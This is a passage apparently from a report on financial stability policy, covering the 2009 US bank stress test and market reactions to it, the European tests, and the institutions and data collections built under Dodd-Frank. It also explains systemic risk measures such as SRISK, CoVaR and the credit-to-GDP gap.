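| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

Halving the two-year projections is crude because losses do not arrive evenly. Even so, the pattern fits the economy. Mortgage losses were much lower than in the scenario, while credit card losses, which tend to follow unemployment, were slightly higher. GMAC was an exception, since in several categories it lost more in 2009 than the test had projected for both years.

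In a speech in the spring of 2010, the Comptroller of the Currency, John Dugan, made a similar comparison and found losses far below the halfway mark (OCC, 2010). GAO asked the Federal Reserve to publish a full comparison after the two years ended. According to a later GAO record, the Federal Reserve never did, although it disclosed actual and stressed results in the annual tests that followed.

Low losses do not show that the test was wrong, because the supervisors were not trying to predict the banks' actual losses. But the banks never went through the recession in the scenario, so nobody found out whether $75 billion in additional capital would have been enough.

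### Whether investors learned anything new

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked for the answer in share prices. The full numbers are in their working paper, where Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied four events:

- the announcement on February 10
- a "clarification" between February 23 and 25, when the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no need to nationalise banks
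- the paper on methods of April 24
- the results of May 7

They first estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial shares, using data from July 2006 to June 2007. They then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the three days around each event. GMAC had no traded shares, which left nine banks with a shortage and nine without.

| Event | Banks with a shortage | Banks without a shortage |
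|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Clarification | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Methods | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Results | +12.8% | +3.1% |

In February, before there were any results, shares of the banks later found to be short of capital rose by about a quarter, while the others barely moved. Investors evidently already knew which banks were weak. The weak banks' shares rose again in May, perhaps because the total shortage was $75 billion, less than the $100 billion to $200 billion analysts had expected.

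The economists then tested whether the size of each bank's shortage was news to investors. They used each bank's share-price jump in February to estimate the shortage investors had expected. After they controlled for that jump, banks with larger shortages did worse when the results came out. The published version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), also concludes that investors had worked out which banks were short but not by how much.

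This second finding is less secure because it rests on eighteen banks and an indirect measure of what investors expected. All the banks also heard the same news on the same day, and bank shares tend to move together, so the eighteen price changes provide much less evidence than eighteen independent ones would. *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, 2020) corrected for this. The rise in May was still a large 17 percent for the banks with a shortage, but it could no longer be distinguished from chance. The rise in February, estimated at 32 percent, remained statistically significant after the correction.

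The price of insurance against the banks' defaults is some evidence that the results mattered. Sahin and colleagues found that this insurance became cheaper in May for the banks without a capital shortage. Peristiani and colleagues found that it became cheaper for the banks with a shortage, relative to the others. Investors probably did learn something from the results, but they reacted more clearly to the news about what the government would do.

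### Public money behind the test

The Treasury had promised at the outset to buy shares, through its Capital Assistance Program, in any tested bank that could not raise the capital it needed privately. It could do so because the $700 billion rescue law was already in place. This promise is a leading explanation of why people believed the test.

Suppose supervisors find that the invented bank is $10 billion short and nobody has committed to supply the money. If they publish the figure, lenders may run before the bank can sell any shares. Supervisors who foresee this have a reason to choose a milder scenario or accept the bank's optimistic numbers, and investors who know this will distrust a good result. A backstop removes much of the problem, because supervisors can report a shortfall more safely when lenders know that someone will cover it. Some observers told GAO that publishing such results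 without federal capital could cause runs, especially on weaker banks.

The nineteen banks had already sold the Treasury $216 billion of preferred shares, more than the original capital shortage of $185 billion. As a backstop, the Treasury was willing to consider swapping those shares for ones that could convert into common equity when a bank needed it. The swaps could therefore have covered much of the shortage without new public money, although the shares were not spread among the banks in proportion to their needs.

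The February jump in share prices fits this explanation, but it is not direct evidence that people believed the results, which were more than two months away. Shareholders had feared losing everything if the government took over weak banks, so they would have welcomed Bernanke's statement even if they had expected the test to be worthless.

No bank used the Capital Assistance Program, and the Treasury closed it in November. Ross, Rhee and Metrick, in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*, ask whether this was a success or a sign that banks feared the cost and stigma of government money. Both could be true, because a bank that wants to avoid having the government as a shareholder will try harder to sell shares to private investors, which is what officials wanted. The government showed that it would pay if it had to by rescuing GMAC with money from a separate programme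 for the car industry.

Public money was not enough without the test, since investors still doubted the banks in early 2009 after months of government aid. Smaller banks could also apply for the new capital, as Ross and colleagues note, but supervisors did not test them or commit to bringing each one up to a set level. In the three days of the February clarification, the tested banks' shares rose 13 percent on average, while those of the next fifty largest banks hardly changed.

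### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors ran their own tests in the next two summers, and some of the banks that passed were soon in serious trouble. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks, and seven failed, with a total capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By the end of November Ireland had agreed to an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks. In July 2011 eight of 90 banks failed, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably, and in October the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

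Europe's backstop was much weaker than America's. Each government had to support its own banks, no common European fund could put capital into them directly, and investors doubted whether some governments could pay their debts. Supervisors in those countries could hardly announce a huge capital shortage with confidence that the state would cover it.

But the tests also differed in other ways. Investors most feared that a government would default, but the 2010 test counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, which excluded most of the bonds. Dexia's immediate problem was that it relied on short-term borrowing and its lenders were leaving, which a capital test does not measure. The SCAP did not measure it either, but in 2009 American banks could borrow from the Federal Reserve and sell debt with an FDIC guarantee. Better scenarios and a test of whether banks had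 enough cash would have made the European results more believable, even with the same weak backstop.

The European results did give investors some new information, and investors can learn from the details of a test even if they distrust its verdict. Sahin and colleagues review several studies of the 2011 test, including one by Petrella and Resti that found a modest but significant market reaction, and one by Beltratti that concluded that investors had been unable to tell beforehand which banks were short of capital.

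### Disclosure and the wider recovery

Geithner argued that the test would help by replacing a "cloud of uncertainty" over the banks with transparency. Officials normally keep examination results secret, but the SCAP gave investors comparable loss estimates for nineteen banks, broken down by type of asset. Outsiders could then check the supervisors' conclusions against their own. Officials and credit rating agencies told GAO that publication had strengthened confidence, though many of them had helped run the test or had taken it.

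The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) pointed out that officials released results only for the adverse scenario. Some bankers complained that the Federal Reserve had not fully explained how it calculated losses. This secrecy may have helped by making the test harder to game than OFHEO's published model.

The United States continued to publish stress test results after the Capital Assistance Program closed, so later tests offer some evidence on the effect of disclosure alone. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors treated these results as news about both banks' resilience and how much they could pay out to shareholders. Sahin and colleagues found that reactions after 2009 were smaller and statistically weaker than those to the SCAP. Results can therefore inform investors without a special fund to support the banks, at least in calm times, when a bad result is unlikely to start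 a run.

The general recovery is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. American share prices reached their low on March 9, two weeks into the test, and had been rising for two months when the results came out. Geithner said the shortage was smaller than many people had expected partly because markets had improved and fear of a severe recession had eased. SRISK, which estimates banks' capital shortages using share prices, also fell after May 2009, but it would have fallen in any recovery that lifted bank shares.

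The recovery cannot explain the jump in February, when the market as a whole was still falling, but it could explain much of why banks found buyers for their new shares between May and November. A bank can raise $10 billion much more easily when its share price is climbing. If the economy had followed the adverse scenario, more banks might have ended up like GMAC, and the Treasury's promise would have mattered more because officials would have had to keep it.

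## The data and institutions built from 2010 to 2019

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law written in response to the crisis. It created a council of regulators with a duty to monitor the whole financial system, gave the council a research office, and required annual stress tests of large banks. By the end of 2019 regulators had responded to most of the gaps that the crisis had exposed, though some of the new data arrived slowly and part of the repo market was still missing from the data.

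| Gap in 2008 | Response |
|---|---|
| No authority had to monitor the whole system | Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) |
| Agencies kept their data to themselves | Office of Financial Research (OFR) |
| Records listed the same firm under different names | Legal entity identifier |
| Officials could not tell who would lose on Lehman's derivatives | Reports of individual derivatives trades |
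| Regulators knew little about hedge funds' borrowing | Form PF, a confidential filing |
| Supervisors had to request banks' loan details in mid-crisis | Regular loan-level reports and annual stress tests |
| The New York Fed did not know how cash moved inside Lehman | Daily liquidity reports from the largest banks |
| Money market funds reported full holdings only quarterly | Monthly reports |
| Officials had no daily record of who borrowed through repo | Daily data on part of the repo market |

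### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

The Treasury Secretary chairs the FSOC, whose nine other voting members are the heads of eight other federal agencies and an insurance expert. It must meet at least once a quarter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)*, the council generally cannot regulate anyone itself. It can recommend that an agency tighten its rules, but the agency may decline. The council lets regulators share what they know, but it could not have made the SEC act on Lehman's failed liquidity tests.

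Each year every voting member must either sign a statement that the government and the industry are taking all reasonable steps to keep the system stable, or explain what more they should do. As of February 2018, no member had dissented. A dissenting agency head would have been publicly criticising colleagues, and perhaps their own agency.

The council's strongest power is designation. A non-bank firm that it designates comes under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto. Under rules from 2012, the process had three stages:

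1. Staff screened firms using data that regulators or the public already had. A firm went forward if it had at least $50 billion of assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as leverage of 15 to 1 or $20 billion of debt.
2. Staff studied the firm more closely, still relying on existing information and whatever the firm volunteered.
3. The council requested the firm's own data and voted.

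The council asked whether a firm's distress could spread through losses to its creditors, a fire sale of its assets, or the loss of a service that nobody else could provide. Its first screen, on size and leverage, would have flagged both Lehman and Long-Term Capital Management.

The council designated four firms: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's lending arm, GE Capital. It released GE Capital and AIG after they changed their structure and activities. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation, and the council released Prudential in October 2018, which left no firm designated. The council had not designated another by March 2026, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

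In December 2019 the council made designation harder. It would first look at risky activities across the industry and leave existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider a single firm only if that approach failed, and would then weigh costs against benefits and estimate how likely the firm was to get into distress. The firm also had to pose a risk of severe damage to the wider economy. The council reversed this guidance in 2023 and in March 2026 proposed restoring most of it (Federal Register, 2026).

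A sound argument for the activities approach is that strict rules for one firm can push the same business to its rivals. Designating a firm may also lead lenders to expect a government rescue, which encourages the firm to take more risk. But under the activities approach the council relies on recommendations that agencies can ignore. The likelihood of distress is also a poor test, because officials must predict the shock as well as find the vulnerability. In August 2008 AIG's own supervisor was still comfortable with the firm's access to cash, so a council that had to show AIG was likely to fail could hardly have done so in time.

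### The Office of Financial Research

The OFR is part of the Treasury, but the president appoints its director for six years, with the Senate's approval. Fees on large banks fund the office, so it avoids the annual requests to Congress that weakened OFHEO. The fees first applied to banks with more than $50 billion of assets, and a 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion. The director must still consult the Treasury Secretary on the budget and staffing.

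The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* set up two centres within the office. The Data Center collects, checks and standardises data. The Research and Analysis Center measures risks to the whole system, evaluates stress tests and investigates market disruptions. The office later added a Technology Center to run its computing systems and analytical tools.

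The OFR can demand reports from any financial company to judge whether the company, or a market it operates in, threatens financial stability. It must first consult the company's regulator and use existing data where possible. It can also issue a subpoena if its director finds in writing that the office needs the data. With these powers, the OFR could make data requests routine and so avoid the alarm that officials had feared they would cause by asking for Lehman's derivatives contracts.

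Congress gave the OFR strong legal powers, but in practice the office depended on the goodwill of the agencies whose blind spots it was supposed to find. It got most of its confidential data from other agencies, through a separate agreement with each. Greg Feldberg, a former senior OFR official, wrote in Brookings' *Don't dismantle the post-crisis early warning system* that these agreements took months or years. Agencies also disliked having an outsider analyse their policies. Feldberg mentions an SEC staff memoir that called the OFR's study of asset managers an "act of war against the SEC".

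### The new data

The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code that belongs to a single company. Without such a code, one database may list a firm by its full name and another by an abbreviation, and a computer adding up exposures will count two firms. A public register links each code to the company's name, address and, in many cases, parent. The Office of Financial Research helped set up the global system. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Report and Plan* for fiscal 2021 reports about 396,000 codes in 2015 and nearly 1.5 million in 2019. The biggest increase came in 2018, when European Union rules made the codes a condition of trading for many firms. The codes make it easier to combine records of what a firm owes, although they don't contain that information themselves.

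Dodd-Frank also required firms to report each privately negotiated derivatives trade to data repositories that regulators can search. Firms usually report the terms and both parties within about a day. The CFTC's rules took effect from the end of 2012 and cover most of the market, including interest rate swaps. The SEC oversees swaps on single companies or securities, such as AIG's swaps on individual CDOs, and its rules did not require firms to report these until November 2021. Regulators had some data on credit derivatives before then, and Feldberg recalls that OFR staff used such data to identify companies taking disproportionate risks and presented the findings to the FSOC. But in 2019 agencies were still working on common identifiers for trades and contracts, so it was hard to add up a firm's positions across repositories.

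Hedge fund managers report to the SEC on Form PF. Managers with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter, and smaller ones file once a year. The large managers describe their funds' borrowing, main types of investment and biggest lenders, and how soon investors can withdraw. They have 60 days after the quarter ends to file, so the form can reveal a fund that has been highly leveraged for some time, but it is too slow to follow a crisis. If it had existed in 1998, LTCM's figures for the end of June would have been due on August 29, less than four weeks before its rescue, and figures showing its August losses would have been due in late November.

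Large banks send the Federal Reserve much more detail. Every month they report on individual mortgages and credit card accounts, and every quarter on larger business loans, securities and trading positions. The OFR also has access to these data. In 2009 supervisors had to collect similar information within weeks for the SCAP. The largest banks also file a liquidity report every business day, which lists, by due date, the cash they expect to receive and pay out. They report separately for their major subsidiaries, so supervisors have a better chance of noticing a unit that depends on its parent for cash, as Lehman's London brokerage did.

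In late 2010, money market funds began sending the SEC a full list of their holdings every month. Regulators also barred funds that lend to companies and sell shares to institutions from promising a constant price of $1. Powell (2018) noted in *The Federal Reserve's Framework for Monitoring Financial Stability* that investors then moved to funds that hold only government debt, which are less prone to runs.

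The OFR's own main contribution came last, in October 2019, when it began collecting data on repos that go through a clearing house. This was its first daily data collection. The office uses the data to monitor short-term borrowing, and the New York Fed uses them in calculating a benchmark interest rate.

### Repo without a clearing house

In 2019, no authority regularly collected data on uncleared bilateral repos, which two firms arrange directly with each other. The New York Fed already collected data from the clearing banks that firms use in tri-party repos, as Lehman used JPMorgan. In a third type, the cleared repo, a clearing house guarantees both sides of the trade.

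Hedge funds borrowed heavily through uncleared repos. In *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, Barth and Kahn (2020) wrote that the Office of Financial Research lacked data on this "substantial borrowing" and had no precise or frequent figures on the funds' balance sheets. Barth and Kahn also could not tell how long the funds' loans lasted.

Suppose a hedge fund borrows $10 billion through the clearing house and $30 billion directly from dealers. The OFR sees the $10 billion loan the next day, but the rest appears in the fund's Form PF, perhaps months later. If the dealers raise their haircuts from 2 to 4 percent, the fund has to find about $600 million in cash immediately, and officials see neither the higher haircuts nor the demand for cash.

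Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* cites a more recent Federal Reserve estimate that uncleared bilateral repos make up $4.6 trillion of a $12 trillion repo market. The OFR did not start collecting data on them until the 2020s. This was among the last gaps that regulators tried to close, even though repo had been at the centre of the 2008 panic.

### The annual stress tests

The Federal Reserve turned its 2009 emergency stress test of banks into a yearly exercise. Dodd-Frank required the test for banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve decided to test most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion every other year. It tested 35 banks in 2018 and 18 in 2019.

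The test works as follows:

1. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices, interest rates and other variables over about three years. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the failure of their largest trading partner.
2. Banks supply their loan and securities data. The Federal Reserve estimates their losses and income over nine quarters with its own models, whereas in 2009 it had started from the banks' estimates.
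3. It subtracts the losses from each bank's income and capital and finds the lowest point that the bank's capital ratio reaches.
4. It publishes the results for each bank.

Under the Federal Reserve's published guidelines, unemployment in the scenario normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points and must reach at least 10 percent. The 10 percent minimum makes the test harsher when unemployment is low. Unemployment was 3.7 percent in November 2018, so a scenario written then needed a rise of at least 6.3 points. OFHEO's test used a fixed path for house prices and had no such adjustment.

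Banks had to submit their plans for dividends and share buybacks to the Federal Reserve, which could reject a plan that would leave a bank with too little capital after the stress test's hypothetical recession. For some years it could also reject one if it judged the bank's planning weak. In March 2014 it stopped Citigroup from increasing its payouts for this reason, even though the bank had stayed above the minimum capital ratio in the test.

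In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced this yearly verdict with a stress capital buffer, which sets each bank's capital requirement based on its own test result. If a bank's ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets falls from 12 to 9 percent in the test, and its planned dividends for a year equal 0.5 percent of those assets, its buffer is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 percent. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5 percent. The bank must hold it on top of the basic minimum of 4.5 percent, for a total of 8 percent, and the largest banks face a further surcharge. If a bank's ratio drops below its total requirement, the rules automatically limit its dividends, buybacks and bonuses.

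Large banks' common equity rose from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 percent a decade later. Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said in 2018 that even after the severe recession assumed in the stress test, the largest banks would have more capital than they had held in good times before the crisis. That projection came from the Federal Reserve's own models, so it is not independent evidence that the models were right. The tests probably contributed to the rise in capital by limiting payouts, but regulators also raised ordinary capital requirements in the same years, so the tests alone do not explain it.

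### Can banks learn the test?

Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*, told Congress that the American stress tests had become too predictable. The structure of the main scenario had hardly changed in ten years, while the Bank of England and the European Central Bank had added exploratory scenarios. The testimony compares seven jurisdictions and lists only the United States as publishing specific loss rates for types of asset. Feldberg worried that banks would prepare for the test instead of becoming more resilient, and cited the published model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning.

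Suppose the Federal Reserve's model predicts a 6 percent loss in a recession on every loan of a certain type, but the safer half would really lose 3 percent and the riskier half 9 percent. For a bank with $10 billion of these loans, the model predicts a loss of $600 million, whichever half the bank holds. A bank that knows this can choose the riskier loans, which pay more interest, but it would really lose $900 million in a recession. If many banks do the same, they will all be exposed to larger losses than the model predicts on the same kind of loan.

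Preparing for the test can make a bank safer, at least against recessions, if the bank raises capital or sells loans that do badly in a recession. Feldberg acknowledges that disclosure also helps investors judge banks and helps banks improve their own models. Banks also reasonably complain that their capital requirement jumps from year to year because the test sets it. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve moved further towards the banks' position when it voted to take public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

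These replies justify publishing the results and the general method, but they are a weaker defence of using a single familiar scenario. Feldberg and colleagues at the OFR had proposed using several scenarios about a decade earlier. The Federal Reserve could also keep the scenario that sets capital requirements fairly stable and use others only to look for weaknesses, which would give banks less reason to complain. It introduced such exploratory scenarios in 2024.

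### The Federal Reserve's stability reports

Stress tests examine banks, but much American lending happens elsewhere. The Federal Reserve's staff therefore assess the whole system every quarter, as the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability* explains, using the four groups of vulnerabilities described earlier. In November 2018 the central bank began publishing its assessment twice a year, more than two decades after the Bank of England had started doing so. The first report and Powell's speech on the day it came out gave these readings:

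| Vulnerability | Reading in November 2018 |
|---|---|
| Asset prices | Generally high, especially for risky company debt and commercial property |
| Household and business debt | Household debt in line with incomes; business debt high, with heavily indebted firms borrowing most |
| Leverage in the financial sector | Low at large banks and securities dealers |
| Funding that investors can withdraw quickly | Low risk |

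Staff compare each measure with its own history and flag unusually high readings. They also examine how a possible shock would interact with existing weaknesses. In 2018, for instance, they studied which American banks operated in the markets that Brexit was most likely to disrupt.

Powell said there was no accepted standard for the level at which a vulnerability becomes dangerous, so the report gave no overall verdict. He himself judged that vulnerabilities were "at a moderate level". He also admitted that the Federal Reserve had an incomplete view of leverage outside banks. This mattered because the low reading for leverage relied mostly on the firms that regulators could see best. Sixteen months later, hedge funds' borrowing was a central concern in the Treasury market.

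### Cuts at the OFR, 2017 to 2019

While the Federal Reserve was preparing its first public report, the Treasury was shrinking the office that Congress had created to fill data gaps. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations and Annual Performance Report and Plan* for fiscal 2018 proposed to cut its budget from $101.4 million to $76.1 million and its staff from 223 to 139. The actual figures, for fiscal years ending in September, fell further:

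| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $89.2 million | $76.0 million | $59.9 million |
| Total staff | 219 | 185 | 105 |
| Data and Technology Centers | 107 | 94 | 56 |
| Research and Analysis Center | 53 | 42 | 24 |

A Treasury spokesman quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Trump administration cuts staff at financial markets watchdog* promised "a more efficient organization with a stronger workforce and culture". Critics in Congress argued that the OFR duplicated other agencies' research, and in 2017 the House passed a bill to abolish it, but the Senate did not take it up. The administration also proposed making the office ask Congress for money every year. The FSOC's staff shrank too, and according to the Center for American Progress, the council's 2018 budget cut its staffing target from 36 employees to 18.

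The complaint about duplication had some basis, since the Federal Reserve and other agencies employ many economists who study financial stability. The complaint was much weaker when applied to data collection, because no other agency had the job of finding data gaps across the whole system. Saving public money was not a strong reason either, because fees on banks funded the OFR.

The Treasury had planned to cut the Office of Financial Research to about 140 employees, but a hiring freeze and more resignations than expected after the layoffs left it with 105. The office estimated that filling critical vacancies could take 12 to 18 months. In 2019 its director, Dino Falaschetti, told a House subcommittee that he wanted to expand to about 150 people. By then, the office had published only two working papers that year, according to Morning Consult's *Office of Financial Research Picks Up Hiring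 After Trump Cuts, Director Says* (2019).

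## Numerical measures of systemic risk and their record

*A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics* (Bisias, Flood and colleagues, 2012), the first working paper of the Office of Financial Research, described 31 measures of systemic risk and supplied computer code for most of them. It argued against relying on just one measure, which it called a "Maginot" strategy, after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. A measure designed for one kind of crisis can miss the next kind. Estimates of banks' capital, for instance, would not have revealed that a money market fund held too much Lehman debt.

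Bisias and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had tested any of the measures outside the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Economists designed many of them after that crisis, so a jump in the readings in 2008 is unsurprising. A harder test is whether the readings rose early enough for officials to act.

### SRISK

SRISK is an estimate of how much capital a firm would lack after a sharp fall in the stock market. Brownlees and Engle (2017) present it in *SRISK* as a cheap stress test that needs only public data.

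The calculation assumes that a firm should have capital equal to a fraction k of its assets. Capital here means the market value of the firm's shares, W, and assets are that value plus the firm's debt, D. If the shares lose a fraction L of their value in the crisis, the firm is left with capital of W(1 − L) and assets of D + W(1 − L). Its debt stays the same, because Brownlees and Engle assume that it cannot renegotiate what it owes. SRISK is the capital the firm needs minus the capital it has:

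SRISK = k × [D + W(1 − L)] − W(1 − L)

which simplifies to

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

Brownlees and Engle set k at 8 percent, about the level that well-run large banks keep in normal times. If a crisis halved the value of a firm's shares from $60 billion, and the firm had $900 billion of debt, it would be left with $30 billion of capital and $930 billion of assets. It would need capital of 8 percent of $930 billion, or $74.4 billion, so it would be $44.4 billion short. The simplified formula gives the same answer: $72 billion − $27.6 billion = $44.4 billion.

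The hard part is estimating the loss L. Brownlees and Engle define a crisis as a stock market fall of more than 10 percent within a month. They fit a statistical model to the daily returns of the firm and the market, allowing volatility and correlation to change over time. They then simulate many possible months and average the firm's losses in the crisis months. To get a figure for the whole system, they add up the capital shortages of the firms that have them and ignore the other firms, since a strong bank's spare capital is unlikely to reach a weak bank in a crisis.

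### SRISK before and after Lehman

Brownlees and Engle calculated SRISK for 95 large American financial firms, using only data available at each date. In early 2005, more than three years before Lehman Brothers failed, the ranking already had Lehman, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns near the top. But Citigroup and AIG seemed to have enough capital until July 2007.

The total was less useful as a warning because it barely changed during the housing boom. It stayed near $100 billion from January 2005 until July 2007, just before the panic in money markets, then quadrupled in about six months and peaked at around $800 billion after Lehman's bankruptcy.

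Money and Banking used another version of the calculation, which put total SRISK close to $1 trillion on August 29, 2008, with a peak before Lehman's bankruptcy. Of the ten firms with the highest SRISK that day, excluding Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman and Washington Mutual failed, Merrill Lynch and Wachovia merged into larger banks, and the other six received government capital. The New York Fed had already identified Lehman and Merrill Lynch as weak from its liquidity tests. SRISK would have been more useful as a rough estimate of the whole system's capital shortfall, because officials had no such estimate when they set the size of the October rescue.

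The two versions also date the recovery differently. Money and Banking dates the start of SRISK's sustained decline to May 2009, after the stress test results, while Brownlees and Engle date it to March, when share prices began to rise.

Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK at the end of March 2008, after Bear Stearns had collapsed, predicted how much each firm later borrowed from the Federal Reserve. A model based on size, industry, volatility and the fall in the firm's share price explained 18.2 percent of the variation. Adding SRISK raised this modestly, to 21.5 percent.

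Two Federal Reserve economists, Migueis and Jiron (2020), found that SRISK can understate a bank's expected capital shortage in a crash. Suppose a crash would leave a bank either $20 billion short of capital or with $30 billion to spare, with equal probability. SRISK averages the two outcomes, which gives a surplus of $5 billion and therefore a reading of zero. But a government cannot use the surplus in the good outcome to pay for the shortage in the bad one, so the expected shortage is $10 billion. Their paper, *SRISKv2*, corrects this by counting any surplus as zero before averaging.

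The correction matters most for banks that look healthy. JPMorgan's SRISK was zero for much of the two years before the summer of 2007, while the corrected figure was between $10 billion and $20 billion. In July 2019, the original formula gave zero for four of seven very large American banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, the two largest. The corrected figures for those two were $17.3 billion and $14.4 billion.

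### CoVaR

CoVaR measures how much worse the financial system's possible losses look when a particular firm is in trouble. It builds on value at risk (VaR), a common measure of one firm's risk. If a bank's weekly VaR at the 99 percent level is 8 percent, the bank has a 1 percent chance of losing more than 8 percent in a week. In symbols, where X is the loss:

Pr(X of the bank ≤ VaR) = 99%

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, apply the same idea to the whole financial system, on the condition that one bank is in a certain state:

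Pr(X of the system ≤ CoVaR, given the state of the bank) = 99%

They calculate this once for a week in which the bank's loss equals its VaR and once for a week in which the bank has its median result. The difference is ΔCoVaR:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (bank in distress) − CoVaR (bank in its median state)

Suppose the system has a 1 percent chance of losing more than 4 percent when a bank has a median week, and a 1 percent chance of losing more than 10 percent when the bank's loss equals its VaR. The bank's ΔCoVaR is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. To compare banks of different sizes, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the market value of the bank's shares. If the shares are worth $50 billion, the result is $3 billion.

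ΔCoVaR does not show that the bank causes the system's losses. Two banks that own the same mortgage bonds will lose money in the same weeks even if neither owes the other anything. A supervisor who closed one of them would not reduce the risk from the bonds.

### Low readings in booms

SRISK and ΔCoVaR both rely on share prices, which tend to be high and steady in a boom. If the shares of the firm with $900 billion of debt double in value to $120 billion and the expected loss in a crisis drops to 30 percent, the formula gives $72 billion − $77.3 billion, a surplus of $5.3 billion. The firm's SRISK falls from $44.4 billion to zero, although it still owes $900 billion. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) also criticize SRISK for depending on stock market data with little check against firms' accounts.

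Adrian and Brunnermeier accept that firms take more risk when markets are calm, so systemic risk tends to build up while volatility is low. They call this the "volatility paradox". Capital rules based on current readings of risk would therefore be lax in a boom and strict in a crisis (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, 2011). For example, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, used market estimates of default risk to calculate the capital that international rules would have required for a hypothetical loan portfolio since the early 1990s. The requirement was lowest just before the crisis.

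Adrian and Brunnermeier propose a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR. They estimate how a firm's size, leverage and reliance on short-term funding relate to its later ΔCoVaR, then use the firm's current figures to forecast it. A forecast made with data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed during the crisis. It would have helped a supervisor identify which firms would be most closely tied to the system's losses, but not predict when those losses would occur.

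### The credit-to-GDP gap

Claudio Borio, who had warned at Jackson Hole about rapid growth in credit and asset prices, helped turn that warning into an indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap. The gap is the difference between the debts of a country's households and businesses, as a share of its annual output, and the long-term trend in that ratio. If credit is 170 percent of GDP and the trend is 158 percent, the gap is 12 percentage points. The trend moves very slowly and is calculated for each date using only data up to that date, as officials would have to do.

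Drehmann and colleagues compared the credit-to-GDP gap with many other indicators around more than 40 banking crises in 36 countries. The gap was the best indicator of risk building up, often rising three or four years before a crisis. With an alarm threshold of 10 percentage points, it caught two-thirds of the crises, and its false alarm rate was 16 percent of its rate of correct signals. The Basel III international bank rules use the gap as a guide for the countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones.

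The gap is a poor guide to when banks should use that capital. Credit often keeps growing at the start of a crisis because firms draw on loans that banks have already promised them. A recession can also push the ratio up. If GDP falls by 5 percent and debts stay the same, a ratio of 170 percent rises to 179 percent.

In Britain, the usefulness of the credit-to-GDP gap as a warning depends heavily on the threshold chosen. According to Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a threshold of 9 points signals both the 1991 and 2007 crises but also gives some false alarms. Raising it above 11.5 reduces the false alarms but misses the 2007 crisis, while lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms. Giese, Andersen and colleagues also found that the gap had worked well before past British banking trouble, but cautioned that this did not guarantee future success.

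The trend used to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap is another weak point. The statistical method for estimating it can create patterns that are not in the data, as two economists at the Bank for International Settlements acknowledged in Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*. Using almost 150 years of data from 15 countries, Kauko and Tölö (2019) found in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* that a much more flexible trend worked best. Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2020) still consider credit gaps good predictors in *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*, but note that the results depend on many such choices of method.

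Some critics objected that the credit-to-GDP gap does not follow the business cycle and can indicate that banks should hold more capital when the economy is weak. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* that some of the criticism is based on a misreading of the buffer's purpose. Its main aim is to protect banks from a build-up of risk, not to smooth the economy's ups and downs.

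### Stress indices

A financial stress index summarises how strained markets are now. Its makers take several market indicators, such as the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, the volatility of share prices and the cost of borrowing between banks. They measure how many standard deviations each indicator is from its average, then combine the results. If three equally weighted indicators are one, two and three standard deviations above average, the index is 2.

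Such measures rose sharply in September 2008, when officials already knew that markets were in trouble. An index is more useful for comparing an episode with earlier ones and for judging whether emergency policies are working. Even then, the signals can mislead. Drehmann and colleagues found that the extra interest on risky debt showed current stress better than the credit gap did, but relying on it would too often have led officials to release banks' extra capital at the wrong time.

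| Measure | Main data | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| SRISK | Share prices and debt | Ranking firms by their present shortage of capital in a crash |
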